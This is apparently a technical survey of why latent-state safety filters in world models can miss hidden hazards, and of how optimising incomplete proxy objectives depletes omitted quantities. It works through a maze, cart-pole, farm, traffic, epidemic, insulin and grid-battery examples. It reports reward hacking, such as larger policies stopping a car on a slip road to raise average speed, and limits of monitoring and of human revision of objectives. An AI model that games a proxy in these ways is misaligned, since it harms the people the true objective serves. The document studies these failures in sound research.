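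A monitor that reads only the latent state can miss a hazard even when the encoder is learned and the hazard does not grow. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports a test of this with an image-based world model of a ball in a simulated maze containing a block visible to the camera. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model's latent states for the two scenes were almost identical, with a median distance about a hundred-thousandth of that between scenes from different pairs. A filter using these states refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. A filter using a separate encoder, trained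 on the same inputs with safety labels, judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. The images therefore contained the block's position, but the world model's encoder had dropped it. The block did not move during a run, so the test shows a limit of monitoring but does not show that an omitted hazard can grow.

### What returns when one condition fails

The impossibility proof combines three properties: the latent state contains no information about the hidden variable, the variable grows, and true safety falls without limit as it grows.

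Suppose first that it does leave a trace, so $c$ is not zero. Rearranging the first equation gives

$$x_2 = \frac{\dot{z} - u}{c},$$

so a system that tracks how fast $z$ changes and which actions it took can calculate the hidden variable. The simple model $\dot{z} = u$ is no longer exact either. Its error is $c\,x_2$, so prediction error now gives a warning. The difficulty is noise, which the division by $c$ magnifies. If $c$ is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in measuring $\dot{z}$ becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$. A growing quantity eventually produces a clear signal, but that may come too late. With $\ell = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 0$, safety runs out at $x_2 = 2$, when the trace in $\dot{z}$ is still only 0.02. Mootz and colleagues leave open how much time and how clean a signal such a recovery needs as the trace becomes fainter.

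If the hidden variable instead decays by itself, with $a$ positive, its size never exceeds $V_0 + \kappa/a$, where $V_0$ is its largest possible starting size and $\kappa$ is the strongest push it receives, which in this system is the largest size of $b\,x_1$. A designer who knows $V_0$, $\kappa$ and $a$ can subtract the worst case from the barrier. Mootz and colleagues prove the same for nonlinear systems in which any two hidden states with the same latent history converge at a steady rate.

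The third property fails when the harm has a ceiling. Mootz and colleagues replace the safety function with

$$h(x) = (1 - x_1) - \ell \tanh(x_2).$$

Because $\tanh$ stays below 1, the hidden variable can never reduce the safety margin by more than $\ell$, so the barrier $\phi(z) = (1 - z) - \ell$ is a valid certificate. With $\ell = 0.5$, keeping $z$ at or below 0.5 guarantees safety, even though $x_2$ still grows exponentially without affecting $z$.

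Most physical damage has a limit, since a burnt-out motor cannot burn out again. The strict impossibility result is therefore rarer in practice than it sounds, but a limit on damage does not make the certificate useful. With $\ell = 3$, the same formula requires $z$ to stay at or below $-2$, which may rule out everything the machine is meant to do. If every fibre contains a reachable state in which the motor has burnt out, a certificate formally exists but is negative everywhere.

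### The transfer bound

When the hidden quantity stays within limits, a latent barrier can still guarantee something about the physical state. The guarantee has to allow for errors in the latent model and for differences in safety among physical states that share a latent representation.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out the allowance for model error. In the world model, a barrier may shrink no faster than $\dot{\phi} \ge -\alpha\phi$, where $\alpha$ is a rate the designer chooses. A barrier that starts positive therefore never becomes negative in the model. The real latent state moves slightly differently. If its velocity differs from the predicted one by at most $\gamma$, and $\phi$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in $z$, then in reality

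$$\dot{\phi} \ge -\alpha\phi - L\gamma.$$

When $\phi$ has fallen to $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero, so $\phi$ can fall no further. The margin for model error is therefore $\sigma_\gamma = L\gamma/\alpha$. Lutkus and colleagues also derived a version for stability, which gave an allowance of 3.13 on a simulated cart-pole. Direct measurement gave 1.93, so the formula was moderately conservative.

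Their safety theorem also requires that no unsafe physical state maps to any latent state in the certified region. In the two-variable system with a negative $a$, every latent state has at least one unsafe physical state that maps to it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety for that system, and the zero prediction error does not contradict it.

Mootz and colleagues measure the remaining gap with what they call the *fibre defect*. Choose one reference state $x_z$ on each fibre. The defect is the furthest that true safety can drop below the reference among reachable states with the same latent state:

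$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big], \qquad E(x) = z,\ x \text{ reachable}.$$

If $\bar{D}$ is the largest defect on any reachable fibre, the transfer bound is

$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -(\sigma_\gamma + \bar{D}).$$

Physical safety is at least the barrier's value minus the variation that the latent state does not capture, and it never falls below zero by more than the sum of the two margins. The bound holds if the barrier starts at or above $-\sigma_\gamma$, if $\bar{D}$ is finite, and if the designer sets the barrier no higher than true safety at each reference state.

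A floor below zero limits how unsafe the system can become but does not keep it safe. To keep it safe, the filter has to hold the barrier at $\bar{D}$ or higher. The designer must then recheck that the available actions can enforce this stricter limit.

Sensor noise causes a similar problem but has a different remedy. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a drone flying through a gate with a load hanging beneath it. Checking safety only at the best estimate of the drone's state gave a pass in 4.1% of evaluations where the worst case within the sensor error failed. Checking the whole range of possible states raised the number of collision-free flights from one in five to five in five. Better sensors would shrink that range, but a fibre stays the same size until someone changes the encoder or gives it an observation that distinguishes the states.

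### A worked example

Mootz and colleagues set $b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, hold $x_1$ at 0.5 with zero action, and let $x_2$ start anywhere from $-0.5$ to 0.8. The latent model is exact, so $\sigma_\gamma$ is zero. The barrier is $1 - z$, which stays at 0.5 whatever happens to $x_2$.

For positive $a$, the hidden variable settles towards $0.5/a$. Its largest reachable value is either that limit or its highest starting value of 0.8, whichever is greater. With $x_2 = 0$ as the reference state, the defect is half of this value:

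$$D = 0.5 \times \max\{0.8,\ 0.5/a\}.$$

| Decay rate $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Latent barrier | Floor on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | none | 0.5 | none |

At $a = 0.8$, safety is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.1, and a run with $x_2 = 0.8$ initially starts at exactly that level. At $a = 0.5$, worst-case safety reaches zero. At $a = 0$, the hidden variable neither decays nor amplifies itself, but the constant input from $x_1$ makes it rise steadily. A run that starts at 0.8 becomes unsafe after 0.4 units of time.

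The third row is like a pan on a hotplate whose temperature levels off above the burning point. The hidden quantity is stable and has a finite bound, but the system still ends up unsafe while the barrier stays at 0.5. The designer can use the bound to work out what to change. At $a = 0.25$, holding $x_1$ at one third or below would keep true safety at zero or above. But to find that limit, the designer has to know that $x_2$ exists and how quickly it decays.

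### Detectability

In a larger system, a quantity missing from the latent state now may still affect it later. For example, heat might lower a battery's voltage, which slows a motor that the camera can see. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a test that covers such indirect effects. Write the system as $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ with latent state $z = Cx$. A direction in the state space is *unobservable* if a difference along it never affects $z$.

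Two states that differ only in an unobservable direction produce the same latent states and therefore receive the same actions. The actions cancel out of the difference $d$ between them, which leaves

$$\dot{d} = A\,d.$$

The physics alone determines whether the difference grows or dies away, whatever the controller does. Mootz and colleagues call the safety function *safety-detectable* if it does not depend on any unobservable direction along which differences grow. If it is safety-detectable, the fibre defect is finite and every properly calibrated barrier carries over with a finite margin; otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden direction lies exactly on the border between growth and decay.

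An engineer can check this condition before training a controller, because it involves only $A$, $C$ and the safety function. For a learned encoder, though, someone must first write down the physics of the quantity the encoder may have omitted.

Stabilising a machine requires more of the encoder than certifying one safety limit. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* proves that a controller using only latent states can bring a linear system to rest if and only if every direction that does not decay is observable through the encoder. The paper also shows that ordinary training need not produce such an encoder. If the unstable part of a system does not affect the stable part, an encoder can keep only the stable part, rescaled to a bell-shaped distribution. The present latent state and the action then determine the next latent state exactly, so the prediction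 loss is zero. The loss term that spreads out the latent states, also used in LeWorldModel, is at its minimum too. The training loss therefore cannot fall any further, even though the encoder omits every growing direction.

The proof shows that training can end there, but not that it usually does. In a simulated cart-pole task, a linear controller computed from a latent model trained this way failed in all ten trials. It succeeded in all ten after the researchers added a loss for reconstructing the actions taken between two latent states. But planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even without the added loss, so those encoders had evidently kept enough information about the pole, in a form the linear controller could not use. In a harder task with a walking robot, searching did not make up for the missing loss. The robot advanced 9.15 metres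 on average with the loss and less than a metre without it, although poor predictions could explain some of that gap.

The added loss keeps a quantity in the latent state only if actions can change it within the few steps the loss covers. The world model in the maze test used this loss, and its latent state still omitted the block, which the ball's movements do not shift.

### A cart that runs off its track

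Mootz and colleagues' second example is also a cart-pole, in which a cart on a four-metre track balances a pole hinged on top. Their encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's response to a push depends only on those two numbers and the push, not on the cart's position or speed. The latent state's future can therefore be predicted exactly from the latent state and the push, even though the cart's position is omitted. Safety is measured by $h = 1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position in metres from the centre. This is the distance to the nearer end of the track, scaled to equal 1 at the centre and 0 at either end.

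Both runs began with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre of the track. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, already moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent states, prediction errors and actions were identical in the two runs. The first cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second left the other end after 1.8 seconds. These times are consistent with balancing the pole adding a drift of roughly 0.22 metres per second to both carts, with the second cart already moving faster than that in the opposite direction.

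The cart's position grows at a steady rate, which is the borderline case that the linear theorem excludes. Mootz and colleagues therefore apply the definition of a certificate directly. The latent state and the action can both stay at zero while the cart travels any distance with its pole upright, so no certificate exists. Slow drift is enough for this result, which matters for quantities such as wear that build up without accelerating their own growth.

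### Encoders trained to keep the cart's position

Mootz and colleagues chose the pole-only encoder by hand. To see how trained encoders compare, they taught small neural networks to compress the cart-pole's four state variables into two. The loss, averaged over the training samples, had three parts:

$$J = \lVert \dot{z} - A_z z - B_z u \rVert^2 + (K_z z - u)^2 + w_s\,(R_z z - p)^2.$$

The first part rewards predicting how the latent state moves, and the second rewards reproducing an expert controller's action $u$. The third, the *safety-readout loss*, rewards a latent state from which a linear formula $R_z z$ recovers the cart's position $p$. The researchers trained 30 encoders with $w_s = 10$ and 30 "plain" ones with $w_s = 0$, all on the same 40 eight-second recorded runs. They left one plain encoder out of the comparison below because its controller ran the cart off the track.

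| | Plain | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error $\gamma$, mean and range | 0.96 (0.23–2.27) | 1.29 (0.38–3.49) |
| Variation of safety within a fibre, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is usable if the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the two margins, because the formula then implies safety in at least one region. The drop in fibre variation is unsurprising, since the extra loss directly trains the encoder to represent the cart's position. It is more informative that prediction error did not separate the groups. Its ranges overlap, and it was slightly higher on average for the encoders with usable bounds, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have had no reason to prefer them.

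The count of 29 out of 30 depends on the rate $\alpha$, which was 4 in this comparison. The count was 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at a rate of 2 and 30 at a rate of 8. None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any of these rates. The calculation is also strict, because it allows twice for differences in safety among the states the system visited, first in the barrier's calibration and again in the fibre margin.

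The cart can stay on the track without a guarantee that it will. It did so in every test run in 59 of the 60 cases, including 29 of the 30 plain encoders. Those 29 encoders probably kept some information about the cart's position because they needed it to imitate the expert's pushes, which depended on position. The failure that the theory allows occurred with the remaining plain encoder. In one of its five runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier, calibrated on the four successful runs, was still at 0.26.

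The paper is a preprint. Its encoders are far simpler than the world models in the earlier sections, since they take the true physical state as input and have no memory. Their training used true states, exact rates of change and an expert that could measure everything, none of which an image-based robot would normally have. The margins are estimates from samples, not guarantees, and the researchers did not build a working safety filter. The two-variable proof does not depend on these details, but the experiments provide little evidence about how often large world models completely omit a growing quantity.

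### Neglect under zero input

In the impossibility proof, the hidden variable $x_2$ worsens because it needs correcting and the controller never acts. The controller does not search, and no score improves as $x_2$ grows. A controller that measured $x_2$ could correct it. With $b = 1$ and $a = -1$, for example, holding $x_1$ at $-2x_2$ turns the growth into decay. In the cart example, balancing the pole sets the first cart moving, but the drift does not improve the controller's score. Neither example is evidence that a stronger search would make the omitted quantity worse.

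In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the controller's own actions cause the harm. Their filter overrides an ordinary controller when necessary to keep one variable of a three-variable linear system from becoming negative. Without the filter, the ordinary controller brings the whole system to rest. With it, the protected variable stays nonnegative, but another variable grows without bound for one setting of the system's parameter. In a cart-pole version, the filter keeps the pole within 60 degrees of upright by pushing the cart, and the pushes add up until the cart drifts away. An extra condition on the cart's motion stops the drift, which is possible because the controller can measure the cart. Removing the filter prevents the growth in the linear example, whereas $x_2$ in Mootz and colleagues' system grows without any controller.

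## How optimisation uses up what its objective leaves out

In the cart and two-variable examples, the controller's score did not improve as the hidden variable got worse. On a farm where the planner's score counts only the crop, the score may well improve as the aquifer drains. Pumping more groundwater increases the crop, so the best-scoring plans drain the aquifer, and a stronger search finds those plans more reliably.

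In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising an objective that leaves something out must lead to a loss of this kind. Their theorems concern the written objective and don't refer to latent states, so they apply whether or not the planner represents what it uses up.

### A model of an incomplete objective

In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each number is an *attribute*, something people value, such as crop output, groundwater or soil depth. The intended objective $U(s)$ is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up.

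Physical limits stop people from having as much as they like of everything. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ is continuous and increases with every attribute. At the limit, raising one attribute therefore means lowering another. Each attribute $s_i$ also has a minimum value, $b_i$.

The designers give the machine a proxy, $\tilde{U}$, that includes only some of the attributes. The proxy is also continuous, and it increases with each attribute it includes. The machine then moves the world through a continuous series of feasible states. The only assumption about the machine's search is that it eventually succeeds, so that the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

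### Why unmentioned attributes end at their floor

By Theorem 1, if the world settles at a final state $s^*$, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there.

1. Suppose the world settles at $s^*$ with some unmentioned attribute $k$ still above its floor.
2. Lower attribute $k$ by a small amount. Because $C$ goes up with every attribute, it now goes down, which leaves some slack in the constraint.
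3. Use the slack to raise a mentioned attribute $j$ a little. Because $C$ is continuous, some small increase will fit.
4. The new state is feasible. Its proxy score is higher than before, since the proxy goes up with $j$ and ignores $k$.
5. So $s^*$ did not have the highest feasible score, which contradicts the assumption that the machine succeeds.

The physical content is in step 3. Giving up some of $k$ has to free something that $j$ can use.

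Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that running an attribute down to its floor "may not even be suboptimal". If a unit of groundwater always converts into one unit of crop, and people value the crop twice as highly as the water, they would choose to empty the aquifer.

### An illustration with crops and groundwater

Take a farm with two attributes and invented numbers. Crop output $q$ is in the proxy and remaining groundwater $w$ is not. Neither can be negative, and they share one limit:

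$$q^2 + w^2 \le 100.$$

People value $q + w$. The farm starts at $q = 2$ with as much groundwater as the limit allows, about 9.8. The planner then increases $q$ while staying at the limit.

| Crop $q$ | Groundwater $w$ | True value $q + w$ | Water lost per extra unit of crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| 7.1 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 2.1 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 4.9 |
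| 10 | 0 | 10 | no limit |

At first the trade is worthwhile, because an extra unit of crop uses only a fifth of a unit of water. Near $q = 7.1$ the extra crop and the water it uses are worth the same, and beyond that point the water is worth more. The proxy score rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show where the true value peaks.

Over most of the range, the farm is no worse off than at the start. A planner that stopped at 95% of the largest possible crop would leave the farm at 12.6, better than the initial 11.8. The farm ends up worse off than it started only because the search continues for the last 2% of the crop. A farm already at $q = 7.1$ would be worse off from the first step.

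If the two attributes instead had separate limits, $q \le 10$ and $w \le 10$, as might happen if the crop depended on rain alone, the planner would still raise $q$ to 10, but the groundwater would stay at 9.8 and the true value would rise to 19.8. Step 3 of the proof fails here because reducing the water no longer allows more crop. The planner's objective still omits the water, so its actions could waste some by accident, but it no longer has to use up water to improve its score.

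The outcome also depends on the floor, the lowest level to which the pump can draw the groundwater. If the shared limit applies again and the pump's intake is too high to draw the groundwater below 5, the largest possible crop is 8.7 and the true value ends at 13.7, still higher than at the start. With a floor of 2, the true value ends where it began. With a floor above 7.1, the planner never gets past the peak in true value.

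The harm in this illustration occurs only if the crop and the groundwater share a constraint, optimisation continues past the point where the trade stops being worthwhile, and the groundwater can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gain in crop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a constraint of the same sum-of-squares form for a content recommender with four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two attributes they put in the proxy, optimising it eventually left the true value lower than at the start.

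### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 says when an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm, and how much. Pick any level of true value $u$, however low. Optimisation is *$u$-costly* if driving the proxy to its highest value brings the true value down to $u$ or below. The theorem concerns the set of feasible states that are worth at least $u$:

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}.$$

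If this set is compact for every $u$, then optimising any incomplete proxy is $u$-costly whenever an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. If the set is not compact for some $u$, the guarantee does not hold.

A compact set contains its own edges and does not extend to infinity. Here, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. A constant rate of exchange breaks this condition. Suppose the constraint is $q + w \le 10$, the true value is $q + w$, and the amount of water, $w$, can fall indefinitely below zero. Trading water for crop one for one then keeps the true value at 10 however much is traded, so the states worth at least 10 form an endless line. The proxy can grow without limit along this line without reducing the true value.

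The proof that compactness leads to harm resembles the proof of Theorem 1. On a compact set, the proxy reaches its highest value at some state. If the floor is low enough, reducing the unmentioned attribute slightly from that state leaves slack to raise a mentioned one, which lifts the proxy above its highest value in the set. A machine that maximises the proxy must therefore end up outside the set, where the true value is below $u$.

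Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the true value gained per unit of the shared limit used up. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute, with the slope of every term in $C$ staying above some positive number. Diminishing returns of this sort are common, which makes the condition fairly plausible for many resources.

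The requirement of a sufficiently low floor is harder to meet. The amount of groundwater cannot fall below zero, so in the illustration the true value cannot fall below 10 and the unlimited loss in the theorem cannot occur. Assessing a real case requires an estimate, which the theorem does not provide, of how far the attribute can fall and how much value would be lost as a result.

### Depletion without representation

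The planner can drain groundwater without representing it. Suppose the farm's world model has a single variable, the pump setting, and correctly predicts a crop of $q$ at every setting $q$ from 0 to 10. The planner compares the settings and chooses 10, which scores best, and the aquifer empties. This happens because plans with higher scores use more water, even though the planner never searches for ways to use it up.

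Adding $w$ to the latent state would not change the choice, because the proxy would still not depend on $w$. It would only make a better proxy possible, as with heat in the hotplate example.

The single-variable model is exact only because the illustration leaves out time. On a real farm, the wells would eventually run dry and the crop would fail too. A world model trained in years when water was plentiful would then make false predictions, which can cause harm through a separate mechanism.

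### Objectives that people revise

Both theorems assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed what happens when people inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

If the machine can take any action that raises the proxy, inspections cannot guarantee any benefit, because between two inspections it could destroy a vast amount of an attribute the proxy omits to slightly raise one it includes. The only safe course is to switch the machine off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it never reduces an omitted attribute more than it must to achieve its gain in the proxy.

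For an efficient machine, their Theorem 3 gives a way to choose the proxy. People should include the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, as many as the proxy has room for, and treat the others as fixed at their current values. Close enough to the present state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises the true value, because whatever the machine frees up under the shared limit comes from an attribute people currently care less about and goes to one they care more about. The result assumes smooth functions with no increasing returns.

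The crop's sensitivity on the farm is $1/(2q)$ and the groundwater's is $1/(2w)$. These start at 0.25 and 0.05, so the crop belongs in the proxy. They become equal at $q = w = 7.1$, where the true value peaks. People who check the farm often enough can therefore stop the planner near this peak, even though the proxy omits water.

How often inspections are needed depends on the planner's speed. If it can raise the crop by at most 1 between inspections, it goes from 2 to 7 in five steps. One more step takes it to 8, a slight overshoot that leaves the true value at 14.0. A planner that can go from 2 to 10 between inspections will have emptied the aquifer before anyone looks. In general, true value is guaranteed to keep improving if the machine cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between revisions of the proxy. If the machine can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, which is the aim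 of penalties on side effects, then repeatedly revising the proxy leads to the best feasible state, provided each proxy mentions both the most and the least sensitive attributes.

These results depend on demanding conditions. The inspectors must measure the groundwater each time and know what it is worth, and the machine must not interfere with the revisions. Regular revision does little to protect a bearing if nobody inspects it.

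### Goodhart's law and proxies that mention everything

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so the highest scores partly reflect favourable noise. In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but stops doing so at extreme values. In the causal variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't influence it, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. In the adversarial variant, other parties exploit the proxy for their own aims. Depletion on the farm is mainly extremal, since crop and true value rise together up to $q = 7.1$ and diverge beyond it.

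The theorems cover only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth (2026) objected to this limitation. A proxy might instead depend on every attribute in a simplified way, and Neth considers such proxies equally worth studying.

On the farm, optimising a proxy that counts groundwater at half its true worth leads to a crop of 8.9 with 4.5 of water left, for a true value of 13.4. If the proxy counts the water at a fifth of its worth, the true value ends at 11.8, about where it started. So an objective can be considerably wrong about a resource's worth and still protect it, but a very small weight may achieve nothing.

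Cross and colleagues show that optimising a proxy can lead to the worst outcome even when the proxy agrees with the true values almost everywhere. Their simplest model has finitely many states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. A proxy is accepted if it disagrees with the true values on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If no state has a true value of 1, some accepted proxy will lead optimisation to the worst state unless $\beta$ is below one divided by the number of states. Below that threshold, only an exact copy of the true values is accepted.

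Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.0 is wrong about only one setting in four, yet optimising it causes the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so even 99.9% agreement would not rule out such a proxy. This result shows that such a proxy can exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, whereas Theorem 2 applies to every incomplete proxy that meets its conditions.

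Cross and colleagues also found a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are still harmful. Including a resource in the objective therefore does not guarantee its safety.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most recorded reward hacking has done little harm and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards. Their theorems, which concern much larger losses, give conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe and danger comes from great competence. Under the same conditions, limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the danger and gives good results. Similarly, on the smaller scale of the farm, a moderate search improves matters and a complete one makes them worse.

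### Simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of how stronger optimisation affects the intended objective. They wrote nine proxies for four simulators, covering road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and an Atari game. For each proxy, they trained policies with neural networks of various sizes, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They scored each policy on both the proxy and the true reward. The policies learned by trial and error in the simulators themselves, so a world model's false predictions cannot explain the results.

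The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases the drop was abrupt, with larger networks behaving differently from smaller ones.

The clearest case is a simulated slip road joining a motorway. The intended objective was a short average journey time with little acceleration, but the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journey time. Policies with small networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. The case meets all three conditions: the cars compete for the same stretch of road, only the larger networks found the extreme solution, and there is practically no limit to how long a car can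 wait.

The other cases are less like depletion. In the epidemic simulator, the proxy counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. The policy with the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The harm was that the public would face strict rules and see little reason for them. In the insulin simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At \$0.32 a unit, the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it avoided, at \$1,350 each. This counts as a failure only because the intended objective was to save money.

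Four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. One underweighted acceleration in traffic, another underweighted health in the epidemic, and the other two were for the Atari game. One Atari proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned points for passing checkpoints, so optimising the proxy raised the score too.

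The type of error in the proxy seems to have mattered. Three of the four proxies that gave the right quantities the wrong weights were harmless. Of the five that measured something else, or only part of the road, four were harmful. This fits the farm, where giving water half weight prevents most of the loss, but nine proxies are too few to establish a rule. The harmless proxies were also shown to be harmless only within the range tested. When Pan and colleagues trained for longer on an Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement, the true reward first rose and then fell.

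### Proxies that agree with the goal in ordinary conditions

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated even where optimisation did harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. The definition starts from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as normal human driving. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ is acceptable at the outset if its correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

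They tested this in three of the same types of simulator, as well as on a language model and a small grid world. In their insulin simulator, the true reward reflects the patient's health and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. This reverses the roles in Pan and colleagues' version and is closer to the case of a neglected physical condition. Each figure in the table is the median true reward from five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

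| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty for unfamiliar situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than ordinary behaviour every time, by a factor of 25 in traffic and 8 in insulin dosing. With the penalty, optimising the same proxies gave better results than ordinary behaviour. The penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in the epidemic. These are additional cases in which optimising a proxy did no harm, although the same proxies caused serious harm without the penalty.

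A theorem explains why the penalty helps. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the discounted average reward of policy $\pi$, let $\pi_b$ be the base policy, and let each $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - J(\pi_b,\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

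The left side is the true improvement. On the right, $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations and actions under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. The bound therefore guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy improvement is larger than the $\chi^2$ term, which shrinks as the correlation gets stronger. The bound does not apply to a policy that reaches situations the base policy never does, such as an empty aquifer when ordinary farming never empties one.

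Penalising unusual *actions* failed to improve on the base policy in the epidemic and insulin simulators. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at every step, each action looks almost normal, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual *states* catches this because glucose is part of the state. The same reasoning suggests that a penalty on unusual states would miss a slow change in a quantity that nobody measures.

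The table shows the penalised policies at their best penalty strength. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not tell which strength was best, although the theorem suggests a value. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same definition more cautiously by training the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

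### Battery cells cycled for a year

The traffic, epidemic and insulin results all come from simulation. Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020), in *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, measured the loss in real lithium-ion cells. A grid battery can earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, but using it also wears it out. The researchers calculated a year of charging and discharging in advance from Belgian market prices for 2014. Their objective was, in slightly rearranged form,

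$$\int \Big( \theta\, P(t)\, \lambda_{\text{el}}(t) + (1-\theta)\, \frac{dC}{dt}\, \lambda_{\text{deg}} \Big)\, dt.$$

Here $P$ is the power sold, $\lambda_{\text{el}}$ the electricity price, $C$ the battery's remaining capacity and $\lambda_{\text{deg}}$ the price of lost capacity. Capacity falls over time, so the second term is a cost. With $\theta = 1$, the objective includes revenue but not ageing. With $\theta = 0.5$, it weights them equally.

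They then ran each of three plans on two real cells in a room kept at 25°C and collected 347 days of data. The first plan maximised revenue alone. The second included a simple cost for ageing, based on how much charge passed through the cell and at what power, and kept the cell between 10% and 90% full. The third used a physical model of how the cells age. The revenue figures below are for a cell of 10 watt-hours.

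| Plan | Revenue in the test | Capacity lost | Years to 20% loss | Revenue by then, per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | €0.117 | 14.4% | 1.4 | €16 |
| Simple ageing cost and charge limits | €0.094 | 2.5% | 8.1 | €76 |
| Physical model of ageing | €0.110 | 1.7% | 11.7 | €129 |

The last two columns are linear extrapolations from the measured loss to a 20% loss, a common definition of the end of a battery's life. Reniers and colleagues give the lifetime revenues for the two plans that counted ageing. The same calculation gives about €16 for the plan that did not. Because it ignored ageing, that plan earned the most during the test but by far the least over the battery's life.

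It used the cells hard because its objective gave it no reason not to. They charged or discharged at full power about 40% of the time and sat completely full or empty the rest. Cells age faster when they rest at a high charge. The plan with the physical model often charged them only partly and left them at a low charge between trades.

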